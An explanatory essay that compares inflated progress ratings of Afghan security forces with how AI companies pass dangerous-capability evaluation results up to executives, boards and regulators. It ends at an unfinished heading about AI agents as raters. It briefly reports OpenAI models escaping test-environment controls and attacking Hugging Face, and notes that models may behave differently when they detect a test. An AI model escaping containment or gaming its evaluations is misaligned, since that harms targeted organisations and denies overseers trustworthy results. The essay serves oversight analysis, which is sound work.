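# Optimistic reporting chains: what inflated progress reports in Afghanistan show about overseeing AI deployment

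## What an optimistic reporting chain is, and the two cases compared

A reporting chain is the series of people and offices that pass a result from those who measure something to those who decide what to do about it. The chain is optimistic when the result looks better at the top than the evidence at the bottom supports, whether or not anyone lied. The best-documented example is from the war in Afghanistan, where from 2005 the United States and its allies graded the Afghan army and police units they were paying for and sent the grades through several headquarters to Washington. AI companies now have similar chains. A team tests a new model for dangerous abilities, and its findings go up to the people who decide whether to release the model, and sometimes on to a regulator.

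The United States spent nearly $90 billion on the Afghan security forces, which collapsed in August 2021. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) was the independent watchdog over that spending. Its *Final Report* (2025) says the Afghan government's fall exposed a fragility "concealed by years of confident assertions of progress."

### Four ways a result improves on its way up

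One way to make a report optimistic is to choose among true results. SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) shows that between early 2012 and mid-2013, the number of Afghan army units with the top rating rose from 20 to 93, while the number of police units with that rating fell from 65 to 64. A briefing could present only the army figures without including a false number.

People can also soften a report's wording. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) quotes a senior US Army officer: "You find ways to qualify your answer. It's not quibbling—it's assuming risk." Other officers said "we met the intent" or "we got creative."

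Leaving information out takes even less effort. SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) found that between 8% and 44% of police assessments never reached headquarters each month from September 2009 to February 2010. Headquarters filled the gaps with old ratings, some from four months earlier, without marking them as old.

A unit's rating can also rise because the definition of a grade changes. In September 2010 an Afghan army unit needed more than 85% of its authorised critical equipment to earn the grade "effective with advisors" for equipment. From August 2011 it needed 75%, so a unit at 80% could move up a grade without receiving any more equipment. However, SIGAR found that some thresholds rose, and the officials who renamed the grades said they did so because ratings had become inflated. A grade can also have several definitions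 at once. Around the end of 2009 three documents defined the top grade, CM1, differently. One allowed for foreign air support, medical evacuation and artillery, another required more than 85% of full capability, and the third referred to independent operations. A reader in Washington with the third definition in mind would think a CM1 unit more capable than a rater using the second had meant.

None of this requires anyone to lie. The person who picks the army figure believes the army matters more, and the person who carries forward an old rating thinks it is better than a blank. Each can defend the step to a colleague. But the next office starts from the more favorable version and usually cannot see the earlier one.

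### The Afghan chain

The adviser team was at the bottom of the chain. Its members were the foreign soldiers or contractors who trained an Afghan unit and usually also rated it. SIGAR describes how the ratings moved up the chain in early 2010. Adviser teams rated each army battalion and police district every month. Regional commands gathered the ratings and sent them to ISAF Joint Command, the NATO headquarters in Kabul, where a small bureau checked them and merged them into one briefing. The US Department of Defense used that briefing in its reports to the President and Congress. A 2008 law required the department to tell Congress how many Afghan units could operate alone, how many needed foreign support and how many were not ready. By the end of March 2010, the reports on 280 units had been condensed into two rows of four numbers.

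The four-point Capability Milestone (CM) scale, on which CM1 was the best grade, came into use in 2005. Congress created SIGAR in 2008. ISAF Joint Command took over the ratings in late 2009, and in April 2010 it replaced the CM scale with the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool (CUAT). Two months later, SIGAR published the first independent evaluation of the CM scale and found it unreliable. The command changed the CUAT's grades four times by August 2011, and in July 2013 it replaced the tool with a monthly report on whole brigades and regions. In 2014 NATO classified its assessments, according to The World's *NATO has suddenly classified details Afghan military and police capabilities* (2014), and at the end of that year foreign troops ended their combat role. The United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in 2020 and then limited its airstrikes. In May 2021 it withdrew the contractors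 who maintained Afghan aircraft, and in August the Afghan forces collapsed.

Optimistic reports alone did not bring down the Afghan security forces. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) lists six short-term causes, beginning with the decision to withdraw, and eight systemic ones, including weak oversight and assessment. The Defense Department, which had denied SIGAR access to its staff for the study, disputed some of the conclusions. The Afghanistan War Commission is also preparing an official account and now seeks August 2027 as the date for its final report, according to its *Interim Report 2026* (2026).

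### The AI chain

In an AI company, the basic measurement is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. People use the results to judge whether the model is safe to use or release. An evaluation team might give a model fifty hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The team sends its results to an internal safety group, which compares them with the company's safety framework, the published rules on which results require which safeguards or a halt. Frameworks typically include capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger measures.

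The safety group advises the executives, who decide on release. The executives report to the board or one of its committees. At OpenAI this is the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay or stop a release. Regulators and the public come last, and they mostly see what the company writes for them, such as a system card, which reports a model's evaluations and safeguards, or a risk report, a longer argument about how much danger the company's models pose. Companies arrange these offices differently, so the right-hand column below is a simplification.

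| Step | Afghan security forces | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adviser team | Evaluation team |
| 2 | Regional command | Internal safety group |
| 3 | ISAF Joint Command | Executives |
| 4 | Department of Defense | Board committee |
| 5 | President and Congress | Regulator and public |

An invented case shows how the four routes could combine here. Suppose an evaluation team reports that a model completed a dangerous task in 3 of 20 attempts, and adds that the team had only two days to get the best out of the model. The safety group writes that the model "succeeds occasionally." On the executives' slide this becomes "no reliable capability." The board hears that the model is below the threshold, and the system card reports that testing did not show the ability. Each author could justify their sentence to the previous author. But neither the board nor the system card's readers learn about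 the 3 successes in 20 attempts or the two-day limit, which was the best reason to suspect that the true rate is higher.

The two cases differ in where the decision-makers sit in the chain. In the Afghan case, the President and Congress were at the far end. In an AI company, executives in the middle can halt a release, so a warning passes through fewer offices before it reaches someone who can act on it. It still has to pass through just as many to reach an outsider.

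### Research on bad news

Psychologists have studied the reluctance to pass on bad news, known as the mum effect, since Rosen and Tesser ran an experiment on it in 1970. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment. While each of 36 participants worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was absent, should phone home for news, which was good in some cases and bad in others. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing the absent participant walked in. All but one of the 36 mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82% also said so, compared with only 26% when it was bad, even though the actor asked whether they knew anything more.

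A follow-up in 1972 by Tesser, Rosen and Conlee matters more for reporting chains. The participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. Both actors left, the news arrived by phone, and one actor returned. When the actor expecting the news returned, every participant passed on good news and half passed on bad news. When the other actor returned, 85% told him about the call and whether the news was good or bad. People seem to have held back only from the person the news would hurt. In a hierarchy that person is often the boss, such as the general whose campaign depends on the Afghan army or the executive with a launch date. An outside reviewer is closer to the other actor. This is an extrapolation, since neither experiment put anyone in charge of anyone else.

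A less personal medium doesn't seem to help either. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a later experiment with 309 people, compared conversation, text message and email, and found people reluctant to give bad news whichever channel the recipient had used to contact them. The pattern fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a wish to look good. An explicit duty to report may help more. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers and told them to pass budget approvals and refusals to their subordinates. The students most often delivered bad news face to face, although the researchers had expected them to use memos. However, they were passing news down the hierarchy, not up, and could hardly have stayed silent.

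Early research on how news travels up an organisation includes studies by Athanassiades (1973) and Roberts and O'Reilly (1974). *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) summarises both. Distortion depended on the sender's ambition, sense of security and trust, and on the degree of authority in the organisation. The findings suggested that people were especially reluctant to send negative information to superiors. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* reviews several role-playing exercises, including one in which O'Reilly and Roberts collected data from subjects playing managers in a staff department. In another, Boyles and Wicker (1977) had people act out research and development projects, and the subordinates passed on only about 54 to 65% of the information they had. Some of that filtering is useful,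 because a supervisor could not read everything.

A model that Sah and Stiglitz published in 1986 predicts that a middle manager with more superiors will pass more upward, since somebody will check it again. Reitzig and Maciejovsky looked at about 10,000 assessments of proposals for new products and processes in a large consumer goods company, and found cases of the opposite, where managers passed up less as the hierarchy above them grew steeper. In their laboratory follow-up, subjects stopped sending ideas up mainly because they believed that their effort would not affect the outcome. Fear of criticism played a minor part. That last result may not apply to safety warnings, because a rejected product idea rarely ends anyone's career.

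The closest evidence comes from the US Army. Wong and Gerras, two professors at the Army War College, held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. They started from a 2002 study, which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days, and it was seldom acceptable to admit that some of it had not happened. In most discussions, officers at first firmly denied that anyone reported falsely, but after about twenty minutes they began to give examples. In one squad, the smartest soldier took an online course nine times, once for each member. For months, a captain reported that 90% of his vehicles were ready, though he believed that they would all break down if anyone ordered them to move.

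The people who received these reports often knew they were inflated. "Nobody believes the data," a Pentagon staff officer told Wong and Gerras. A colonel described the same pattern in ratings of partner forces, which dropped to red when a new American unit arrived and climbed to green as it prepared to leave. In Afghanistan, officials at ISAF Joint Command also noticed that new adviser teams gave lower ratings than their predecessors, but they had a more innocent explanation. They said the newcomers lacked the earlier team's observations.

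Wong and Gerras call all this lying, but most of the officers did not. Wong and Gerras attribute the difference to "ethical fading", in which people who have been forced to sign enough forms come to see a false entry as paperwork rather than a moral choice. Group discussions can show how this happens but not how often, and many of the examples concern training records that nobody needed. People might take more care with a warning about a dangerous model, but they might also treat it as paperwork if it arrives on the same kind of form.

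### The arithmetic of handovers

A chain can lose most warnings even if every office in it is fairly reliable. Count the Afghan unit's own figures as the starting point, and the Afghan chain has five handovers. Suppose that each passes a warning on intact with probability 0.8, a number chosen only for illustration. The chance that the warning reaches the top is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

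or 33%. Raising every handover to 0.9 brings it to 59%. If warnings fared no better than the average piece of information in Boyles and Wicker's experiment, between 5 and 12% would arrive.

If there is also a separate channel from the bottom to the top, such as an inspector who reports directly to Congress or a line from staff to the board, and it works half the time, the warning fails only when both routes fail. The probability of that is 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.34, so the warning arrives 66% of the time. Adding a mediocre second route improves the warning's chances more here than a large improvement at all five handovers would.

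The calculations assume that a warning's chance of passing one handover does not depend on the others, and that the separate channel is no more likely to fail when the chain fails. Real organisations break these assumptions, because one deadline can put everyone under pressure at once. Suppose the organisation is calm half the time, when every handover works, and under pressure the other half, when each handover works with probability 0.6. The average is still 0.8, but only 8% of warnings get through under pressure. If the separate channel works 90% of the time in calm and 10% under pressure, it raises that 8% only to 17%. Over calm and pressured times together, it adds about 5 percentage points, compared with 33 for the independent channel. A second channel therefore helps most when the people who run it are not under the same deadline.

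### How far the comparison goes

The comparison between Afghan ratings and AI evaluations is an analogy, so it can suggest where to look for problems in an AI company but cannot show that there are any.

The two cases share some features. The raters have a stake in the results, because adviser teams graded units they had trained and a company's evaluation staff test a product their salaries depend on. Both chains also build summaries from other summaries. When SIGAR asked ISAF Joint Command for two months of the army assessments behind its briefings, the command had no copies and could not get a full set from the regions. Both face pressure for progress, from a withdrawal timetable in Afghanistan and a release date at the AI company.

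Reports are much easier to check in AI than they were in Afghanistan. In February 2010 SIGAR's auditors asked to visit a top-rated police district, but American police mentors in the region refused because the district was not secure. In AI, a second team can rerun many tests on the same model within days if the company gives it access. No enemy hides the facts or attacks the testers, although a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

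Commercial pressure, however, may make the AI chain more prone to optimistic reporting than the military one. ISAF Joint Command had no competitor to lose business to if it reported bad news and slowed down. An AI company that holds back a model may lose revenue to a rival that does not, so it has a direct, near-term financial reason to favor optimistic results.

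## Deciding what a rating measures

A rating that counts the wrong things can be too high before anyone reports it. In Afghanistan, the CM rating depended heavily on what a unit had, but readers in Washington took it as a measure of what the unit could do.

### How the CM rating worked

An adviser team working with a police district filled in a form called the Capability Endorsement checklist, which covered personnel, equipment, facilities, training and skills such as command and intelligence. SIGAR found in its 2010 audit that 70% of the measures were quantitative, covering how many people and how much equipment and training the unit had. The other 30% combined the answers to 156 questions, which could be answered yes, no or "not observed." The form then produced a rating, even if the team had left many of the questions unanswered, and commanders could raise or lower it afterwards. An adviser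 in Kunduz province told the auditors, "If your numbers are good, the form will spit out a high CM rating," and said the result implied far more competence than the team was trying to report.

Teams with army battalions had more freedom. They graded personnel, command and control, training, supply, and the quantity and condition of equipment, added an overall judgment, and sent in the result as a narrative, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Half of the factors were quantitative. SIGAR thought army ratings might therefore depend less on counting, and some evidence supports this. In March 2010, 6 of the 35 army units with an overall CM1 had less than half of their authorised equipment, so judgment could apparently outweigh a bad equipment figure. That judgment was not necessarily sound. A NATO adviser who had worked in the south said the rating "had no relation to an Afghan unit's ability to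 operate independently."

CM ratings covered manning, training, equipment, facilities, supply and command. The Defense Department told Congress that they simply showed the first three, which SIGAR called inaccurate. Counting resources could overrate or underrate a unit. Advisers described fully supplied units with corrupt or incompetent leaders, and poorly supplied ones that performed well. But the United States kept delivering vehicles and weapons, so the part of the rating that counted them tended to rise whether or not the unit improved.

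Bati Kot, a police district in Nangarhar province, had the top rating when SIGAR's auditors visited in March 2010. It had 10 vehicles but only 3 people who could drive them. The rating counted the vehicles but not the drivers, so it overstated how many vehicles the district could send out at once.

The personnel grade of one army battalion, the 1st of the 3rd Brigade in the 205th Corps, shows the same problem in more detail. The battalion had 796 authorised posts, 795 soldiers assigned to them and 469 soldiers present for duty. The rating compared the first two figures:

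795 ÷ 796 ≈ 99.9%, which earned a CM1 for personnel.

Comparing the soldiers present with the soldiers assigned gives a different grade:

469 ÷ 795 ≈ 59%, which would have earned a CM3.

The records held all three numbers, and the battalion's grade changed by two steps on a four-point scale depending on which two were divided. The battalion was an extreme case of a common problem. In the same month, 99 of 150 army units had the top personnel grade, but only 74% of the soldiers assigned to combat units were present. The police count was similarly weak because it treated officers on loan elsewhere as "available." Advisers and Afghan officials also told SIGAR that the target itself, authorised strength, was too small for the work in some units. If so, those units were short of people even at 100%.

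The rating also described a unit only at the time it was assessed, although the stated goal was a force that could sustain itself. Between February 2009 and January 2010, 20 of the 51 army units that had held a CM1 fell by at least one grade, as did 22 of the 31 police districts. The Waza Zadran police district had once held a top rating, and in April 2009 it was still due to graduate from its training programme. In July its advisers found 6 of its 53 authorised police there, and by February 2010 it was at CM4. These falls show that raters did lower grades, which counts in the system's favor, but someone who read "CM1" as a lasting achievement was often wrong within a year.

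### One grade with three definitions

Even a rater who looked past the numbers had to know what CM1 meant, and three competing definitions appeared within six weeks. The definition that allowed for foreign support came from an ISAF Joint Command order of 30 November 2009. The order also required army advisers to start using the police checklist, and the checklist version of the same date contained the 85% standard. The definition that referred to independent operations came from the western regional command on 10 January 2010.

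Three honest raters could agree on all the facts about a battalion and still rate it differently if each used a different standard. For example, a battalion might fight well and have 80% of full capability but rely on foreign helicopters to evacuate its wounded. It would pass under the order and fail under the checklist. Under the western definition, it would pass only if the rater thought a unit could be independent while relying on foreign helicopters.

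The checklist was also a poor fit for the army. It still included a question about whether the police followed Afghan criminal law, and by February 2010 very few army teams had adopted it.

### The dispute over the CUAT

The CM scale's successor, the CUAT, fixed part of this. Afghan units now reported how many soldiers were present for duty and how much equipment worked, along with the totals, so a rater could no longer fill in the form without seeing a figure like the battalion's 469. The adviser team used these figures to judge 14 areas, such as leadership and logistics. It also gave the unit an overall grade and wrote comments to justify it.

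But the titles of the grades kept changing. The table below follows the full list in SIGAR (2013), except that it omits a change in September 2010 that affected only the colors.

| Level | April 2010 | July 2010 | October 2010 | August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effective with advisors | Independent | Independent | Independent with advisors |
| 2 | Effective with assistance | Effective with advisors | Effective with advisors | Effective with advisors |
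| 3 | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Effective with assistance | Effective with assistance | Effective with partners |
| 4 | Barely effective | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Developing | Developing with partners |
| 5 | Ineffective | Ineffective | Established | Established |

"Effective with advisors" was the best grade in April 2010 and the second best in July, so counting units by that title across the summer would have mixed units in the top grade with units in the second. A worse change came at the bottom of the table in October 2010, when "ineffective" became "established." The new word sounds like praise, but the definition later in force described a unit barely capable of planning or directing operations even with a partner's help.

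The public argument was about the top grade. At a hearing in July 2012, Johnson and Pickup (2012) presented *Afghanistan Security*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. They said the top grade had changed from "independent", which meant a unit could carry out all its missions without help from foreign forces, to "independent with advisors", which let a unit call for those forces when necessary. The minimum level of personnel and equipment had also fallen, from 85% to 75% of what the unit was supposed to have. They attributed the larger number of units with the top grade partly to these changes and the removal of some checks on units.

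ISAF Joint Command called this "incorrect and misleading" in a reply included in SIGAR's *Report to the United States Congress* (2012). The command said that changing the title did not change the definition, and that it had added "with advisors" to make clear that a unit might keep some foreign support after becoming independent. It also said that the lower threshold had no effect on the standard for operational effectiveness.

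That denial is hard to reconcile with the Defense Department's account, because Johnson and Pickup had taken their explanation for the rise from the department's report. SIGAR compared the written standards in its 2014 audit and found some support for both sides. The standards for the overall grade had stayed broadly the same through all the changes, as the command said, but the thresholds for the component areas had changed, and some had become harder to meet. For example, a police unit could earn the third level for training in April 2010 if more than 33% of its personnel had completed basic training, but from July it needed at least 50%.

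My reading of the evidence would be too generous to either side if I stopped there, because an overall grade was a judgment that drew on the components.

A lower equipment requirement could therefore raise a unit's overall grade even though the written standard for that grade stayed the same. GAO, the command and SIGAR did not estimate how many units' grades rose for that reason. The renaming cannot explain the later jump from 20 to 93 top-rated army units, because that happened entirely under the August 2011 definitions. By the time of that jump, however, advisers were leaving many units unrated.

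### How the measure sets the headline in AI

In AI, the choice of measure can decide which company appears to be ahead. People can completely solve ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, but the leading models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, in a run that used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and was verified by the test's makers, ARC Prize. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Using only correct scores, a report could put OpenAI 21 points ahead by comparing its adapted-setup score with Anthropic's standard-setup score, or almost 9 points behind by comparing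 both models on the standard setup.

The adapted setup is a legitimate test. Someone who wants to misuse a model will also adapt their tools to it, so a safety team needs to know the best result anyone can get. The standard setup is better for comparing two models under the same conditions.

Defining a rating also means choosing how often the model has to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some model had already answered wrongly. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. They averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

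For an assistant that handles payroll, the stricter score is the honest one. For a dangerous ability it would be badly misleading. Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 10% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88,

or 88%, while the chance that it succeeds all 20 times is practically zero. An attacker needs only one success. A company that demanded consistency before it counted an ability as present could report that a model is safe on the same data that ought to worry it.

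### How Anthropic has changed its thresholds

Capability thresholds have the same weakness as the Afghan grades, because their definitions can change while their names stay the same. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was the first safety framework of its kind.

The company rewrote the policy in October 2024. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, objected that the new version barely covered models that act against their developers. It mentioned autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and runs without human help, only in a parenthetical note. The old policy had also referred to "containment," which covered both escape by the model and theft by outsiders, while the new one referred only to security. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the old containment rules had not really addressed escape at ASL-3, the next level of safeguards.

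Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025 and presented both as minor. In March it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI research threshold into one for models that could do an entry-level researcher's job and another for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. In May it used a footnote to narrow the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. This change left the capability thresholds alone but made it easier to say that the company had met the security standard attached to them.

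The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that after more than two years it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as also finding its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. The officials who renamed the CUAT levels similarly said that raters had a limited understanding of how the levels differed.

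Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated what the company would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. Under the policy as it stood in 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. After the change, a reader had to check the consequences of a threshold as well as its wording. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, narrowly sided with the company. It argued that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't keep, but that the net effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how its competitors reacted.

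By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy further, to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

In November Anthropic gave two answers in two days on whether the research threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes this threshold as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. On 9 November Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." On 10 November the company told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

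Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. A board member who read only the system card would still have misjudged how close the danger was. But unlike with most of the Afghan changes, the broader measure here produced the more worrying result, and Anthropic disclosed it. Frequent rewording makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company is lowering its standards, though it is not in itself a sign that the company is doing so.

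### Countermeasures

The most direct remedy is to test how well a unit performs its mission. Advisers who planned and fought alongside Afghan battalions could see how the units performed, and SIGAR thought they could judge this better than advisers whose governments restricted what they could do. But fighting alongside the battalions was dangerous and took a lot of soldiers. A test also helps little if it measures the wrong mission. Until February 2012, the CUAT used the same template for the army and the police, so it graded police on fighting insurgents and collected nothing on ordinary policing.

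The tool that followed the CUAT was meant to measure whether units could use their people and equipment in combat. It graded them on leadership, supply, training, command, and the ability to combine different kinds of forces. Much of the information about it was classified, so there is little public evidence that it worked better. Relying more on judgment had already caused problems under the CUAT. Advisers in the north often answered with only "yes" or "no", while those in the west wrote at length but didn't always address the question.

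AI companies can test many tasks more easily, by giving a model the whole task and the tools a real user would have. They can't do this for every task. For example, nobody should build a biological weapon to find out whether a model can help, so those evaluations have to rely on partial tasks. The reports should name the steps that were left out.

The Afghan record suggests that fixing a definition before measuring is harder than it sounds. In June 2010 SIGAR recommended that ISAF Joint Command keep its definitions consistent. The command agreed at least in part with all ten of SIGAR's recommendations to it, but the next month it renamed the CUAT levels for the first time.

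Anthropic provides a better example. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The method was to match or beat everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic said in advance it would judge success by whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate," and in October it declared the goal complete. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording next to the result, so readers can see that the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic describes is with bug bounties on its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic judged its own success, and "more substantial" left room for interpretation, but because the original wording was published, it could not quietly swap the goal for an easier one.

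When a bad definition has to be replaced, the remedy is to report results under both the old and new ones. Suppose 20 units meet an 85% standard and another 15 fall between 75% and 85%. Lowering the standard to 75% immediately raises the count from 20 to 35. If a year later 40 units meet the new standard but only 18 meet the old one, a report that uses only the standard in force each year shows the count doubling from 20 to 40. Including both counts reveals that the number of units meeting the higher standard fell from 20 to 18.

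SIGAR did something close to this in January 2013, after ISAF Joint Command changed how it compared quarters. The new method filled gaps with a unit's most recent rating from the previous 18 months. Under this method, 19 more army units and 31 more police units were at the top level than a quarter earlier. SIGAR published those figures with a chart of only the units that advisers had actually rated in each period, which showed increases of 11 and 22. Readers could see that about two-fifths of the army's apparent gain depended on the method.

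For AI evaluations, a second column may take very little work, because a company that has kept the records of a test can often rescore them under the old rule without running the model again. The column is harder to produce when a threshold rests on expert judgment, because the same experts have to give two verdicts and may be tempted to make them agree.

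## Choosing who does the rating

Adviser teams in Afghanistan were supposed to know the units they rated better than anyone at headquarters did. But they had also trained those units, so a poor rating reflected badly on their own work.

Some teams had this stake in the result but knew little about the units they rated. In its 2010 audit, SIGAR found that ISAF Joint Command accepted ratings each month without checking how much contact the advisers had with their units. After one police team in Kabul also took on a troubled army battalion, it phoned its police districts occasionally instead of observing them, but kept submitting ratings. Advisers in Moqur, in Ghazni province, admitted in their own report that they covered the district too thinly for its rating to be trustworthy. In Waza Zadran, the advisers had not been able to visit the police for months, and their mentoring had shrunk to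 "a few comments or statements put over the radio." Advisers also complained that the training video for the police checklist explained how to fill in the form but not how to judge a unit.

### Why ratings rose more easily than they fell

Teams served short tours, so a unit regularly got a new rater, who tended to give it a lower rating than the previous team had. SIGAR reported in 2014 that some regional commanders had responded by reviewing ratings before approving them, to prevent decreases that the advisers had not justified. Headquarters then read the comments behind every changed rating and asked the team for more information if the comments did not support the change. It did not review unchanged ratings, because it had too few people for the number of reports.

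A new team that thought a top-rated battalion was mediocre might therefore have to defend its view to the region and then to headquarters. If it repeated the old rating, headquarters asked no questions, so a rating that was too high could last as long as nobody tried to change it.

Checking only the changes is reasonable when most existing ratings are right, because a sudden change is then likely to be an error. It works badly when the ratings are inflated, and officials at the same command had cited inflated ratings as a reason for renaming the CUAT levels.

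SIGAR did not report how many decreases the reviewers stopped, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how much the procedure could matter. Suppose that no unit's real ability changes, and that every rating is either correct or one level too high. Each quarter, advisers propose a mistaken increase for 5% of the correctly rated units and a correction for 30% of the overrated ones. Headquarters approves 80% of proposals in either direction. The overrated share, x, settles where new mistakes equal corrections:

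0.05 × 0.8 × (1 − x) = 0.3 × 0.8 × x, so x ≈ 14%.

If a regional review then stops half of the decreases before they reach headquarters, the overrated share rises to 25%. If advisers also get tired of the questions and propose only half as many decreases, it rises to 40%, even though nobody in this example wants inflated ratings.

The police district of Baghlan-e Jadid shows how wrong a rating could become when nobody updated it. The district reached CM1 in August 2008, kept that rating for nine months and graduated from its training programme in June 2009. Its advisers left, and nobody assessed it directly afterwards. The March 2010 summary still listed it as CM1, although an official at ISAF Joint Command told SIGAR that the force had "withered away to the point that it barely functions." American mentors refused to take SIGAR's auditors there. Headquarters staff were already suspicious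 of police data that hardly changed from month to month, but they lacked the resources to analyse it.

### Did new teams just lack the history?

ISAF Joint Command attributed the lower ratings to new teams lacking their predecessors' observations. This would lower ratings if advisers withhold credit for anything they have not yet seen, which is plausible because a careful team would not write that a battalion plans its own operations before watching it plan one. Missing information alone would not lower ratings, since a rater who knows less should make mistakes in both directions. If advisers do withhold credit in this way, ratings should recover within a few months and level off.

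If the outgoing team had instead inflated its ratings to show progress, the ratings should have kept climbing until the end of each tour. That is closer to the climb from red to green that the colonel described to Wong and Gerras. But new teams may also have produced this pattern by starting low to leave room for improvement, so their lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate.

The quarterly totals SIGAR published cannot separate these explanations. To help tell them apart, the command could have asked a new team to rate the unit before seeing the old rating, then read its predecessor's notes and rate the unit again. If specific observations in the notes persuaded the team to raise its rating, the team had been missing relevant history, and the command could have solved the problem by handing over the notes. Extra review of decreases was a poor substitute for handing over the notes,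 because a team without the history would also find it hardest to justify a correct decrease.

### A top rating could cost a unit its advisers

Afghan units had a reason to want lower ratings. When an army unit reached CM1, the coalition reduced support for it and prioritized weaker units. For police, the plan was to withdraw advisers entirely once a district had held CM1 through a monitoring period. The advisers brought protection, expertise, supplies, money and prestige. Advisers and officials told SIGAR that the prospect of losing them discouraged units from improving. A police mentor in the north said his team was the source of all repairs and asked, "what motivation is there to have us leave?"

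An Afghan commander could influence the CM rating by making less effort, even though he did not fill it in. Under the CUAT, he could also understate the figures his unit reported.

SIGAR's evidence for this incentive comes from what advisers and officials said, and the rating histories do not show how strong it was. Of the 20 army units that fell from CM1 in the year to January 2010, 11 had regained it by the end of the period, compared with only 4 of the 22 police districts that fell. Some units and districts may have preferred to stay below the top rating, but others may have been unable to cope with less help. SIGAR attributed the police decline to lost personnel, reassignments and a lack of sustained mentoring.

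Advisers wanted good ratings, while units had reason to prefer low ones so they could keep their advisers. SIGAR concluded that CM ratings overstated what units could do, so the upward pressures, including the heavy weight given to equipment, seem to have been stronger. In general, the direction of the bias depends on the rating's consequences, and the same AI company can face pressure in both directions.

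| Rating | Consequence of a high rating | Pressure on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan unit, rated by its own advisers | Credit for the team's tour | Up |
| Afghan unit close to CM1 | Loss of advisers and supplies | Down |
| AI model on a public benchmark | Attention and customers | Up |
| AI model on a test of dangerous abilities | Costly safeguards or a delay | Down |

Coding and hacking, for example, draw on related skills, but a company gains from a high coding score and a low hacking score. If a new model's coding results jump while its hacking results barely move, a reviewer should ask whether the two groups of testers tried equally hard.

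### Evaluators with a release date

An AI company's own evaluators work to a deadline, like an adviser team whose tour ends on a fixed date. A rushed test for a dangerous ability tends to make the model look safer than it is, because testers who run out of time are much more likely to miss an ability the model has than to find one it lacks.

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives in writing that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (opening of the article reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Some months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments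 and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came out a month before the article and confirms that in July the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. But it attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, so the release timetable may not have hurried that test. The employees complained about monitoring and security, and the article's opening does not accuse anyone of changing a score. The article is good evidence that release dates put pressure on testing at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they made the reported results too favorable.

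Who the evaluators work for also matters. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team. Spreading evaluators across a company could improve their knowledge of the models, just as advisers who fought alongside Afghan battalions saw more of what those battalions could do. The danger is that an evaluator might then report to a manager whose job is to ship the product.

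### AI agents as raters and report writers

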